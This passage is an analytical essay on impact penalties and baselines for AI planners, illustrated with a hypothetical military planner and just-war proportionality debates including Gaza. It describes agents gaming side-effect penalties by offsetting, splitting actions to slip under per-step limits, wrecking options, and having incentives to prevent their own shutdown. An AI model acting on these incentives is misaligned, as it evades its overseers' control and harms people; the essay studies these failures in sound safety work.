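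Many of the agents learned to do this. Every penalty with an absolute measure led to offsetting, and so did truncated relative reachability when it accounted for the number of steps needed to reach a state. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, while agents that offset scored zero. The truncated versions that ignored the number of steps avoided the problem, but only because they never penalized taking the vase off. The agent could always put it back, so no state became unreachable.

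A planner could treat a town the same way. Suppose it earns 100 points for freeing a town, and λ is 0.1 points per death. The baseline is that the forces stop fighting, so the town stays occupied and 30 of its civilians die each month. Once free, it loses 10 a month. With ten months left and an absolute measure, the planner's options are:

- Hold the town: 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80
- Let it fall again at once: 100 − 0 = 100

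The planner scores better by giving the town back, and 200 more civilians die. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions based on it. In the freed town, people will have come home and helped the army. If the enemy kills 150 of them in reprisal, the planner loses 15 points for abandoning the town, but its score of 85 is still higher than it would get by staying.

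A signed measure solves this version of the problem because it counts the 200 lives saved in the planner's favor. But if the freed town is now on the front line and loses 50 people a month to shelling, holding it leads to 200 more deaths than the baseline, and the signed measure also favors giving it up. An accurate count of deaths supports that choice, but the army presumably had reasons for freeing the town that the count leaves out.

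Some offsetting is good. If the planner mined a road for the assault, it should clear the mines afterwards. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues separate good offsetting from bad by whether the effect being undone is part of the objective. Putting the vase back on the belt is wrong because the agent took it off to save it. An agent that opens a door on its way to the shops should close it again, since the open door was never part of its objective.

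### Paying for the town to stay free

As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding every state in which the task remains done. An agent that earns a point for each step the vase is intact has no reason to break it. They concede that nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, but think it reasonable to expect the task reward to cover what the agent should do.

The designer could replace the 100 points for the town with 10 points for each month that it stays free. Holding it then earns 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points a month, and letting it fall earns nothing. In general, the monthly reward has to exceed λ times the monthly deviation.

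Lindner and colleagues have three objections. One is that bad side effects can still occur in states where the task is done, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. At 10 points a month, the planner would hold the town by any method that caused fewer than 100 deaths a month beyond the baseline, such as shelling the villages on the approach roads. A reward of 2.5 points would lower that limit to 25 and still keep the planner from giving the town back under the absolute measure. But to choose 2.5, the designer has to know in advance that the deviation will be about 20.

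Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state to preserve. Protecting supply convoys, for example, earns reward with each trip.

The last objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after it completes its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. I find this the most worrying of the three in war, where a planner should hand over to civilians once the fighting ends. A designer could calculate the reward over a fixed period, whether or not the planner was still running. That would weaken the incentive, but the planner would still have a reason to stay on if it expected the people replacing it to lose the town.

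Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and suggest using a causal graph. The penalty could then stop the agent from undoing anything that follows from the goal, while letting it undo other effects. It would protect the families' return home but let the agent remove the mines on the road. Such a graph is easy to draw for a vase, but drawing one for a war would take much of the knowledge that the designer lacks.

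### When every action looks large

Chaos is also a problem for the comparison, because tiny differences can grow into big ones. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI, since everything an AI does or fails to do changes the whole future to some degree. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think the breakfast should count as high-impact, because many small things could have swung an election that close.

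Suppose every action, from moving a field kitchen to flattening a city, leaves the world the same distance D from the baseline. An action with task reward r then scores r − λD, and doing nothing scores zero. If λD is larger than the highest available r, the planner does nothing. If λD is smaller, the planner picks the action with the highest r, as it would with no penalty. So if flattening the city has a higher reward than moving the kitchen, no value of λ makes the planner move the kitchen instead.

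Lindner and colleagues call the first outcome an inaction incentive. They think it matters less when only unusual actions cause large changes, because an agent can do its normal work without them. Their example of an unusual action is firing onboard weapons, which is routine in a war. They also expect the incentive to grow as agents get better at prediction, because a better forecaster predicts more of the differences its actions make. Making the planner worse at forecasting would be a poor fix, because it needs forecasts to avoid harm.

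Better ways of setting λ wouldn't help here, because if D is the same for every action, any λ penalizes them all equally. This includes the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which addresses a difficulty with tuning by replacing attainable utility's fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often it violates its limits.

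Even without chaos, penalties can push agents towards inaction, though less strongly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant each other favors, some of which damage an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favors (70.5 percent instead of 77.5), so some of the added safety came from helping less. Feedback that traced the damage to particular edits seemed instead to help agents keep granting favors in safer ways.

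Coarser measures do help with chaos. Suppose the penalty compared the dead by name. If the forces stop fighting, 16,000 people die, and under the campaign 14,000 die, of whom perhaps 9,000 would have died either way. The campaign changes the fate of 12,000 people. Now suppose the forces stop but send one aid convoy by a different road. Over a year the small changes spread, so people are standing in different places when the shells land, and 15,990 die, of whom 10,000 would have died anyway. The convoy has changed the fate of 11,990 people, almost as many as the campaign. A plain count of deaths gives a difference of 2,000 for the campaign and 10 for the convoy, which is much closer to what people mean by impact.

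Counting isn't enough by itself, because small events can change the total too. Lindner and colleagues note that coarse features don't make the environment any less sensitive. Suppose the outcome of the war depends on one bridge, which the army has a 50% chance of taking, and 2,000 more civilians die if it fails. The convoy's detour might change the result in a particular run of events, but it doesn't change the odds, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. The planner should therefore compare averages over many possible wars. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities in this way in 2021, and knew of no impact regularizer that did so.

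*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses this kind of baseline to test for side effects, though not to penalize them. Its environment is a gridworld based on Conway's Game of Life, where small disturbances can spread across the board and a single inaction state is useless as a baseline. The test instead samples 1,000 states after the end of an episode, with and without the agent's actions, and compares the average density of each type of cell at each location. When parts of the board changed at random, two samples of pure inaction still differed by about 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing cells. That error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

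They could take those samples one after another from a single run because their boards settle down or keep returning to similar conditions. A war does neither, so the planner would have to simulate it from the beginning for each sample. More simulations would reduce the random error but would not correct any mistake in the simulator.

The penalty also depends on what the planner compares with the average. Suppose an epidemic has a 10 percent chance of killing 5,000 people, whatever the planner does. The average baseline then includes 500 expected deaths. If the epidemic comes and the penalty uses the actual death toll, it penalizes the planner for 4,500 deaths the planner didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline in which chance events turn out as they do in the real world, so that the epidemic strikes in both or in neither, but they don't know how to arrange that outside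 a simulation. Comparing two forecasts made before the event avoids the problem, since both include the same 500 deaths.

A planner can do harm that a coarse measure doesn't detect. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to measure millions or billions of variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that a powerful AI couldn't change much without disturbing some of them. If the only measure is the total number of deaths, a plan that moves the shelling from one ethnic group's villages to another's could leave it unchanged.

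The designer could count deaths separately in each of 100 districts, but this brings back some of the noise. Suppose that 14,000 deaths occur independently and are spread evenly across the districts. Two simulations of the same plan would then differ by about 130 deaths in total. Under an absolute measure that adds up the districts, they would differ by about 1,300, and by more in a real war, where deaths come in clusters. Averaging 100 simulations for each side of the comparison would bring the 1,300 back down to about 130. A signed measure doesn't add this noise, because gains and losses in different districts cancel, but for the same reason it would miss the plan that moved the shelling.

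## Whether the alternative to war must be a permissible one

The initial inaction baseline describes what would happen by default, however bad that is. If a government's default is to starve an occupied province with a blockade, almost any campaign seems mild by comparison. Just war theorists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a war is proportionate, because they must compare its harm with that of something else the state might do. Since 1991 they have argued over whether that alternative must be permissible.

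### From the likely alternative to a permitted one

Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to notice the problem, in *Was the Gulf War a Just War?* (1991). According to McMahan's 2014 essay *Proportionate Defense*, Kavka proposed comparing a war with whatever the state would most likely do instead, which requires only a forecast.

Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim objected to Kavka's rule in *The Just War and the Gulf War* (1993). McMahan, who thinks the objection is decisive, restates it using the example of a state that is considering a humanitarian intervention and will most likely commit genocide if it doesn't intervene. The rule makes the intervention proportionate as long as it does less harm than the genocide would. Suppose the genocide would kill 500,000 people and the intervention 100,000. The signed penalty is then −400,000, so the state gets credit for not committing its own crime,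 and would get more if it had planned a bigger one.

The objection is weaker against a penalty that only measures what a system changed. A planner that replaces a genocidal plan with a less deadly war has reduced deaths, and a designer may want the penalty to reflect this. But proportionality helps determine whether a state may fight at all. A state can't make a war permissible by intending something worse, but a rule that approved every plan with a negative penalty would let it do so.

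Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, agreed that proportionality needs a counterfactual baseline but argued that the baseline "must contain a moral qualifier". One such qualifier sets the baseline at what the state would most likely do if it chose only among its permissible alternatives. McMahan considers this version, without attributing it to anyone, and rejects it as arbitrary because the baseline still depends on the state's inclinations. Two governments could plan identical wars and get different proportionality verdicts because one is more willing to negotiate.

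In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2008) uses two test cases to reach a more exact rule. In one, a nation is considering an immensely destructive war with a trivial just cause. If it doesn't fight this war, it will fight an even more destructive one with no just cause. The prospect of the second war surely can't make the first proportionate, so Hurka excludes morally wrong alternatives from the baseline.

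In the other case, two nations are considering the same war. Without it, one would spend the money on welfare programs for its poor. The other would spend it on tax breaks for the rich, which do much less good but aren't strictly forbidden. If the baseline is what each nation would actually do, the first nation's war is harder to justify, simply because that nation does more good at home. Hurka therefore compares a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted, which gives both nations the same baseline. If D(a) is the number of deaths under alternative a, and deaths are all that counts, his rule gives

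penalty = D(campaign) − the largest D(a) among the permitted alternatives

McMahan replies with a case in which the worst thing a state may permissibly do instead of fighting is to collect money that poor countries owe it, which it wouldn't do during a war. Compared with that alternative, the war benefits the poor countries. On Hurka's rule, this benefit would help to outweigh the deaths of bystanders, and McMahan finds that arbitrary. He also rejects the best permissible alternative as a baseline, because proportionality would then require doing as much good as possible.

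Hurka can answer the debt case because he also restricts which benefits count. He suggests that an economic benefit counts if it results from achieving the war's just cause, but not if it results only from the means of fighting. For example, military spending that ends a recession can't help to justify a war, but stopping a conqueror from driving up the price of oil might. The poor countries keep their money because the state is busy fighting, so this restriction would exclude their gain. A designer who put Hurka's baseline into a penalty without the restriction would bring back McMahan's problem, because the planner would get credit for interrupting unrelated misfortunes.

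### Counting only the effects of fighting

McMahan's own proposal in 2014 was that proportionality should count only the relevant good and bad effects that the defensive action causes, directly or indirectly, instead of comparing whole possible worlds. The main good effect is preventing harm that other people would otherwise inflict. He treats what the state would or could have done instead as irrelevant, so neither the uncollected debts nor the unfunded welfare programs count.

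In his view, those other uses of the money can still make a war wrong. He imagines a state that can afford either a war that would save 10,000 people from being killed or a program that would save 100,000 by eradicating a disease. The war might satisfy proportionality and necessity and still be impermissible, because the state ought to eradicate the disease. This suggests that such choices should be made by the people who assign the planner its task, and that the side-effect penalty should not account for them.

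The proposal still needs a baseline, because "prevented harm" already refers to what would otherwise have happened. McMahan specifies what "otherwise" means, which is that the state does nothing to prevent the threatened harm. He calls this submission, or nonintervention if the state would be defending someone else. In the invented province, submission is the case in which the planner's side stops fighting and 16,000 civilians die. Let C be the deaths that the campaign causes and P the deaths that it prevents. Then

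16,000 + C − P = 14,000

If the campaign kills 5,000 civilians, it must prevent 7,000 deaths. The difference, C − P, is −2,000, the same signed penalty against stopping as in the first section.

Keeping C and P separate does have a use. McMahan holds that a state may kill innocent bystanders only to prevent substantially greater harm to others. A designer can express this with a weight w on the deaths that the campaign causes:

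penalty = w · C − P

With w = 1 the penalty is −2,000, and it becomes positive once w exceeds 1.4. With w = 5, which requires the campaign to save five people for each bystander it kills, the penalty is 18,000. All three calculations use the same baseline, so two people who agree on the baseline can still reach opposite conclusions about the campaign.

In a later chapter in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan gives up on a general formula. He points out that nobody can refrain from an act without doing something else, even if it is only standing still. He had thought it might be enough to compare the harm an act causes with the harm that would occur if the agent did nothing to prevent it. He changed his mind because of unpublished work by Ben Bronner, which drew on cases of overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient for the same result, and preemption,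 in which one cause acts before another that was about to produce the same result.

Suppose the planner's side shells a village and kills 40 people whom the enemy would have killed an hour later. A plain comparison gives a penalty of zero, because 40 people die either way. The causal account sets C at 40, but it also sets P at 40, because the enemy kills 40 fewer people than it would have. With w = 1 the two cancel, so the penalty is again zero, even though nobody would say that the planner's side saved those villagers.

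A designer could count people as saved only if they survive. That fixes this case, but not one in which the planner's side destroys an enemy gun that an ally was about to destroy anyway. The villagers survive either way, so the planner gets no credit under the comparison, although its side did save them. According to McMahan, Bronner concludes that "different counterfactuals are relevant in different cases".

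### Which rule selects which alternative

Suppose the planner's government has three alternatives to the campaign, which would still result in 14,000 civilian deaths over the twelve months. An unlawful blockade that cuts off food to the whole province would result in 20,000 deaths, submission in 16,000, and a negotiated partition that gives up part of the province in 13,000.

| Alternative | Deaths | Signed penalty of the campaign | Rule that selects it |
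|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful blockade | 20,000 | −6,000 | Kavka's, if the government would most likely choose it |
| Submission | 16,000 | −2,000 | Hurka's, if submission is permissible; McMahan's of 2014, by definition |
| Negotiated partition | 13,000 | +1,000 | The likeliest permitted alternative, if the government would rather negotiate than submit |

Kavka's rule gives the campaign its best score because the government intends something illegal. Mellow's moral qualifier rules out the blockade but doesn't by itself settle which of the other two alternatives to use as the baseline. If the qualifier means the most likely permitted alternative, the penalty is −2,000 for a government inclined to submit and +1,000 for one inclined to negotiate.

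Hurka and McMahan both use submission as the baseline. Hurka's rule selects it because it is the deadlier of the two permitted alternatives, while McMahan uses it because it is what doing nothing means, whether or not anything else is worse. Their baselines differ if submission is itself wrong, as it may be if a government has a duty to protect its citizens from an invader. Hurka's rule then excludes submission and partition becomes its baseline, so the penalty rises from −2,000 to +1,000. This change of 3,000 deaths is three times the difference between the planner's two campaigns.

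Requiring the alternative to be permissible also makes the test circular when the alternative involves fighting. The government could instead follow the human staff's existing plan, with 15,000 deaths. But that plan is a war too, so it is permissible only if it is proportionate, and nobody can judge that without a baseline. Hurka's test case avoids this circularity because his second war has no just cause and is wrong for that reason alone. A designer could avoid it by listing only alternatives without fighting, but would then leave out the plan the officers would probably have followed.

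### If the enemy obeyed the law

In Hurka's test cases, the moral condition applies to the nation deciding whether to fight. The enemy in the province is also acting wrongly, and a designer might think it inconsistent to remove one side's crimes from the baseline and leave in the other's. If the enemy obeyed the law and withdrew, 10,500 civilians would die, a little more than before the war because of the damage already done. Against this baseline, the campaign's penalty is +3,500.

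Hurka includes the enemy's wrongdoing in the baseline. In one example, a war to remove a brutal dictator kills 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would have killed 100,000, so the war saves 90,000 people on balance. If the baseline assumed that the dictator obeyed the law, the same war would save nobody and kill 10,000 civilians. Defensive wars are supposed to prevent wrongful harm, and a baseline that excludes the enemy's wrongs leaves them no such harm to prevent. With that baseline, even submission would carry a penalty of 5,500 in the province example.

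The moral condition therefore shouldn't extend to the enemy. It is meant to stop a government from taking credit for avoiding crimes it could simply decide not to commit, and the government under attack can't decide that the enemy will withdraw. The enemy can decide to withdraw, so if it had its own planner, withdrawal would be one of that planner's permitted alternatives, and +3,500 would be a reasonable penalty for fighting on. The two sides have different baselines under the same rule because they have different choices.

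Allies are harder to classify because many militias are only partly under a government's control. Suppose a friendly militia would massacre 3,000 civilians if the army stopped fighting. If the government pays and directs the militia, the massacre is like the blockade, and the government shouldn't get credit for avoiding it. If the militia acts on its own and the government can't restrain it, the massacre is more like something the enemy would do, and it stays in the baseline.

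### The dispute over Gaza

Philosophers have disagreed about this comparison in a real war. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, McMahan (2024) accepts that Israel had a right to defend itself after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, but argues that its war was disproportionate and unnecessary. To estimate how many Israelis the war had saved, he asks what Israel might have done to protect its citizens without invading. He lists nine measures, including a stronger barrier, more troops at the border, better intelligence, dismantling the blockade of Gaza and working toward a Palestinian state. He regards the first five as duties Israel owed its own citizens, and the last few as duties it owed the Palestinians.

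McMahan's calculation uses a figure of 24,000 Gazan civilians killed in the first year, which he derives partly from Israel's own count of dead Hamas fighters and considers unrealistically favorable to Israel. For the ratio of killed to saved, he starts from the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Many people think this is permissible, and he takes five saved for one killed as roughly the limit. For the sake of argument, he then reverses the ratio and lets Israel kill five Gazan civilians for each Israeli civilian it saves, which lowers w in the formula above from 5 to 0.2. The war is then proportionate only if Hamas would otherwise have killed 0.2 × 24,000 = 4,800 Israeli civilians. By his figures, Hamas killed 695 on October 7 and 27 in the four short wars between 2008 and 2021. He calls the probability that it would have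 killed close to 4,800 negligible.

In 2014 he defended a different baseline, holding that what a state could have done instead was irrelevant to proportionality. He left other means of defense to the necessity test, and a better-guarded border is one of them. His conclusion might still hold under the older baseline. If Israel had done nothing new to protect itself, Hamas would have had to repeat October 7 about seven times to kill 4,800 Israeli civilians. But someone who thinks inaction would have emboldened Israel's enemies will find such a toll less far-fetched in that case than behind a well-defended border.

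Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, calls the proposed measures largely speculative judgments made in hindsight. He argues that taking them after the attack could have looked like weakness and invited escalation. He also thinks that counting lives leaves out too much. In his view, Israel could have justifiably responded with force that harmed some innocent Gazans even if it had safely evacuated its border residents and Hamas had merely occupied some territory. Sovereignty, deterrence and the prevention of later atrocities would therefore have to count as benefits too. He adds that nearly all wars would fail McMahan's version of the necessity test.

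McMahan (2025) replies in *Israel's War Against Gazans* that nobody can judge proportionality without asking what would have happened otherwise. Lucas does this himself when he predicts that restraint would have looked like weakness, and his claims about deterrence and stability depend on the same kind of speculation. McMahan concedes that he should have explained his focus on deaths more clearly. But he points out that he also left out other harms of the war, including severe wounds to about 170,000 people, and he doubts that Hamas could threaten Israel's sovereignty.

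McMahan is right that both of them need a counterfactual, but the reply leaves open which one to use. It compares the war with what would happen "were it not to occur", which could mean submission, the nine measures or whatever the Israeli government would actually have done. Lucas's objection is strongest against the nine measures, because a critic chose them and no government has tried them together.

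A parallel exchange concerned whether a state under attack must make the comparison at all. In *A Reply to Statman's Defense of Israel's War in Gaza*, McMahan (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Statman as holding that Israel and Ukraine, once attacked, were exempt from assessing the overall harms and benefits of their wars. McMahan also reports that Statman thinks it unrealistic and unfair to expect a state to hold back because of disproportionate harm to its enemy. If Statman is right, the decision to fight in self-defense needs no baseline, though a planner would still have to choose among ways of fighting.

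McMahan argues that Israel had indefinitely many military options, so some use of force might have been necessary even if the war it fought was not. He adds that a state can achieve its aim to a greater or lesser degree, and a war that achieves less may be better if it does less harm to civilians.

For the same reason, necessity must still take partition into account even if proportionality uses submission as its baseline. Partition saves 1,000 lives compared with the campaign but gives up part of the province, and we can't decide whether that is worth it by counting deaths alone. Partition also needs the enemy's agreement. If the chance of agreement is p and the government submits when talks fail, negotiating results in 16,000 − 3,000p expected deaths, which is fewer than under the campaign only if p is above two thirds. If the government would instead fight after failed talks, Hurka notes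 that the aggressor may use the time to strengthen its military and make the eventual war bloodier.

The next dispute over Gaza was whether talks are a real alternative. Quassim Cassam argued that Israel's only viable strategy was to fight until it had crushed Hamas, because Hamas didn't meet five conditions for potentially successful peace negotiations. McMahan (2026), in *Peace in Gaza*, replies that Israel falls even further short of the conditions and that negotiations don't require both sides to meet them. A designer who leaves negotiation off a list of permitted alternatives because it seems hopeless takes a side in this kind of dispute. The omission rests on a forecast about the enemy, though it may look like a moral judgment.

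### The list a designer has to supply

A planner can't compile the list of permitted alternatives by improving forecasts. A perfect forecast of the blockade would show how many people would starve, but not whether the blockade is permitted. Law can settle some cases, including that one. But whether a government may abandon a million people to an occupier is a value judgment, which someone must make before calculating the penalty. McMahan's causal account works without the list, but setting its weight w is also a value judgment.

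Impact measures were supposed to spare designers from writing lists like this one. The list of permitted alternatives is much shorter than a list of possible side effects, because a government has only so many broad courses of action, but each alternative can have a large effect on the penalty. Under Hurka's rule, the baseline is the worst permitted alternative, so adding one can lower the penalty but never raise it. If someone adds a lawful embargo with 18,000 deaths, the campaign's penalty falls from −2,000 to −4,000, and a plan that kills 17,000 people now counts as better than the baseline. A command that wanted more freedom could add terrible but lawful options, so someone outside the command should write the list.

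Using the best permitted alternative would prevent that padding, but it would give the planner a reason to remove good options. If the planner wrecked the peace talks, partition would disappear from the list and the campaign's penalty would fall from +1,000 to −2,000. McMahan, drawing on work by Daniel Schwartz, discusses a similar case in self-defense, in which a person deliberately gives up a safe retreat and then has to kill an attacker. That person is permitted to do less harm to bystanders than they otherwise would be. Lucas objects that people can normally choose only among the options they have now, and that nearly every state at war has past failures that others could hold against it. A designer could remove the planner's reason to wreck the talks by keeping partition on the list after they collapse, but the penalty would then compare the campaign with a settlement that is no longer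 possible.

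## Restarting the comparison at each decision

A settlement that collapsed in March is a poor comparison for an order that a planner gives in September. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids out-of-date alternatives by starting the comparison afresh at every decision, with the no-op in place of the system's latest action:

b_t = N(s_{t−1})

As before, N gives the state that follows if the system takes the no-op. The effects of the system's earlier actions are already part of s_{t−1}, so they appear on both sides of the comparison and add no further penalty.

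In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues favored this baseline because it penalizes the agent for each action only once, when the agent receives the reward for that action. Once the vase is off the conveyor belt, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Tong and colleagues chose the same baseline for their vat experiment because it doesn't penalize one action several times and always gives an agent that does nothing a penalty of zero.

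A guaranteed penalty of zero for doing nothing is less attractive in a war. If refugees are walking toward a minefield and the planner could warn them, it receives no penalty for staying silent.

### Harm that arrives later

Comparing the two states one step after an action misses delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. A planner could likewise cut the power to a pumping station and cause no deaths that day. When people die of cholera three weeks later, the baseline already includes the disabled pumps, so the deaths are not penalized.

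The usual remedy is to add inaction rollouts. The designer forecasts what would follow from the state after the action and from the baseline state if the system did nothing more, then compares the two forecasts. With the vase on the belt, only one forecast contains a broken vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, who introduced attainable utility and the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), compared the forecasts at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this misses anything that happens after that moment, and took a weighted average over all later moments instead:

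RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · (V_x(s) + γV_x(N(s)) + γ²V_x(N(N(s))) + …)

V_x is again how well a state does on x, and RV_x replaces it in the deviation measure. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per month, the penalty for losing something for good a year from now is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 times the penalty for losing it today. A designer who wants the delayed harm from a poisoned well to count almost as much as the immediate harm from a bomb needs a γ very close to one.

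Rollouts also fix a less obvious fault, which Turner and colleagues show with an off switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two time steps, and the penalty tracks how well it could do at a goal worth one point for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now makes 1 / (1 − γ) points attainable, while waiting one step leaves γ / (1 − γ) attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although staying on and shutting down differ by 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. In a rollout, the agent that waits keeps waiting until it shuts down, so the comparison includes nearly the whole difference.

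The designer has to decide how far ahead the rollouts go. Naiff and Goel observe that a rollout of fixed length amounts to a short initial inaction baseline that begins at the current step. The agent may offset its own actions within the window, and harm after the window doesn't count, so with a three-month window, a mine that explodes in the fourth month adds no penalty.

Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent stops after its current action. If an agent considers jumping, the forecast has it failing to land properly, because landing takes further actions. Suppose the planner wants to evacuate a hospital by first ordering the patients moved to the roadside and then sending buses. The forecast for the first order leaves out the buses, so the penalty covers every patient who would die by the road. The penalty therefore discourages any operation that would be dangerous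 to abandon halfway, which in war includes most retreats and rescues.

Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the agent's current one. The forecast would then include the buses. But the planner would get a low penalty for the first order because of a second order it hasn't given yet, so somebody needs to check that the buses arrive.

### The red light

Rollouts don't address one kind of delayed harm, and Krakovna gives an example. A self-driving car earns its reward by reaching the end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to get there, and afterward it keeps rolling at a constant speed unless it takes another action. Further along there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

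When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will run the light and hit the pedestrian, so the car is penalized immediately. The penalty is the same whether or not the car later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on carries no penalty, while braking departs from the default and might well be penalized. The initial inaction baseline instead compares each outcome with one where the car is still parked and the pedestrian is alive, which gives the car a reason to stop.

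Braking at the light is a form of offsetting, because it undoes the earlier acceleration. The stepwise baseline removes both the incentive to put the vase back on the belt and the incentive to brake. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If the door is left open, a vase will break. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. They conclude that the baseline policy should run from the start of the episode.

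A siege has the same structure. Suppose the planner surrounds a town and the rollout forecasts that 2,000 civilians will starve. The planner incurs the penalty for all 2,000 deaths on the first day. In the third week it could save 1,800 of these people by letting food through, but by then the baseline includes their deaths. Only a signed measure rewards the planner for saving them. A truncated measure gives no reward, and an absolute measure penalizes the planner for preventing the 1,800 deaths.

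As a compromise for tasks where rewards are rare, Krakovna has suggested using inaction from the outset as the baseline but restarting the comparison each time the agent earns a reward. For the planner, the comparison might restart whenever it frees a town. During the assault it would still have a reason to clear its own mines, and afterward it would have no reason to hand the town back. Mines still in the ground at the restart would become part of the new baseline, so she adds rollouts at that point to penalize the planner for them. After that penalty, the planner would have no reason to clear them.

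### Three acts of one campaign

Let h be the total number of civilian deaths over the twelve months, past and future, if the planner's side stops fighting now. At the start, h is 16,000. Suppose the campaign has three acts. First, the planner's side captures an enemy depot, which lowers h to 15,000. It then moves its guns next to a town to prepare for the final assault. This raises h to 15,800, because stopping there would leave the town exposed. Finally, the assault recovers the province and lowers h to 14,000.

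| Act | h before | h after | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the depot | 16,000 | 15,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Move the guns | 15,000 | 15,800 | +800 | 800 | 800 |
| Final assault | 15,800 | 14,000 | −1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | −2,000 | 800 | 3,600 |

The signed total equals the campaign's penalty when the baseline is stopping from the outset. This is no accident of the numbers. The following derivation is original and doesn't come from the papers discussed above. Write h_k for the value of h after act k. The stepwise penalty for act k is h_k − h_{k−1}, and over n acts the penalties add up to

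(h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_n − h_{n−1}) = h_n − h_0

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving 14,000 − 16,000 = −2,000. Under a signed measure, restarting the comparison changes when penalties are applied but not their total, so the ranking of complete plans stays the same.

The result holds under three conditions: the model is deterministic, the no-op doesn't change, and the planner doesn't discount the future.

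In any single war, chance can make the stepwise total differ from the total measured against the original forecast. Suppose an unforeseen drought kills 500 people between the second and third acts, whatever the planner does. It raises h from 15,800 to 16,300 while no act is under way, so no act is penalized for it, and the stepwise total is still −2,000. The campaign now ends in 14,500 deaths, which scores −1,500 against the original forecast of 16,000. In this case the stepwise total is the better measure of what the planner did. If the forecasts are right on average, good and bad surprises cancel out and the two totals have the same expected value.

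The no-op has to mean the same thing at every decision, or the intermediate values don't match. Suppose that after the guns are in place, someone changes the default from a halt to letting the last orders run unattended, which would lead to 17,000 deaths instead of 15,800. The final assault now scores 14,000 − 17,000 = −3,000, and the total becomes −3,200. The planner gets credit for saving 1,200 more lives only because the default changed.

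Discounting gives early acts more weight than late ones. With a factor of 0.9 per act, the total is −1,000 + 0.9 × 800 − 0.81 × 1,800 = −1,738. A plan scores better if its good acts come before its harmful ones than if the same acts come in the opposite order.

Truncated and absolute measures have no such cancellation, so restarting can favor a plan that kills more people. Suppose the planner could also recover the province in a single act that lowers h to 15,500. That plan has a truncated penalty of 0 and an absolute penalty of 500, while the three-act campaign has penalties of 800 and 3,600. If both plans earn the same task reward, the planner chooses the single act under either measure, even though 1,500 more people die.

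These penalties also depend on how the army divides its campaign into decisions. If one order covers both moving the guns and the final assault, h goes straight from 15,000 to 14,000. The truncated total then drops from 800 to zero and the absolute total from 3,600 to 2,000, even though the army does the same things.

### Mines that the planner means to clear

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 work on low-impact AI, has argued that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would accept a loss now to restrict its later choices, because it expects to judge its options differently by then.

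Whether the charge applies seems to depend on how the planner uses the penalty. Suppose the planner mines a road for an assault, and the mines will kill 300 civilians if nobody removes them. Clearing them afterward reduces task reward by 5 points. The measure is truncated, and λ is 0.1 points per death.

At every decision, a planner might score its whole remaining plan against stopping now. Before the assault, it would lose 30 points by leaving the mines and 5 by clearing them, so it intends to clear them. After the assault, the comparison restarts. The 300 deaths would now happen if the planner stopped, so it loses nothing by leaving the mines but would still lose 5 points by clearing them, and it leaves them. A planner that foresaw this would give up as many as 25 points beforehand for a device that forced it to clear the mines, which is the inconsistency Armstrong describes.

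The experiments of Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract the penalty from the reward at each step, and the agent maximizes the total. This agent loses 30 points for laying the mines. It would lose 5 more for clearing them and earn nothing, so it never plans to clear them and never does. Its preferences are consistent throughout, but the same 300 people die.

With a signed measure, both planners clear the road. Clearing earns 30 points whenever they consider it, and restarting the comparison shifts every option's score by the same amount.

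### A limit on each step

Designers may prefer a hard limit to a penalty, such as a rule against any act that raises h by more than 500. This rule blocks moving the guns, and so blocks the campaign that would have ended in 14,000 deaths. But it allows twenty acts in a row that each raise h by 400, taking h from 16,000 to 24,000, because each act is compared with the level the last one reached. A planner could also get the guns past the rule by moving half of them one day and half the next.

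The problem comes from combining the limit with the restart. If the planner had to add up a signed penalty over the campaign, it would be penalized for all 8,000 extra deaths.

Applying the limit to the total since the outset stops the escalation at its second act, when the increase would reach 800, but it also lets the planner build up credit. Capturing the depot lowers h by 1,000, so the planner could then raise h by 1,500 and still be within 500 of its starting value. A designer who doesn't want lives saved in one month to permit killing in the next has to count the increases separately.

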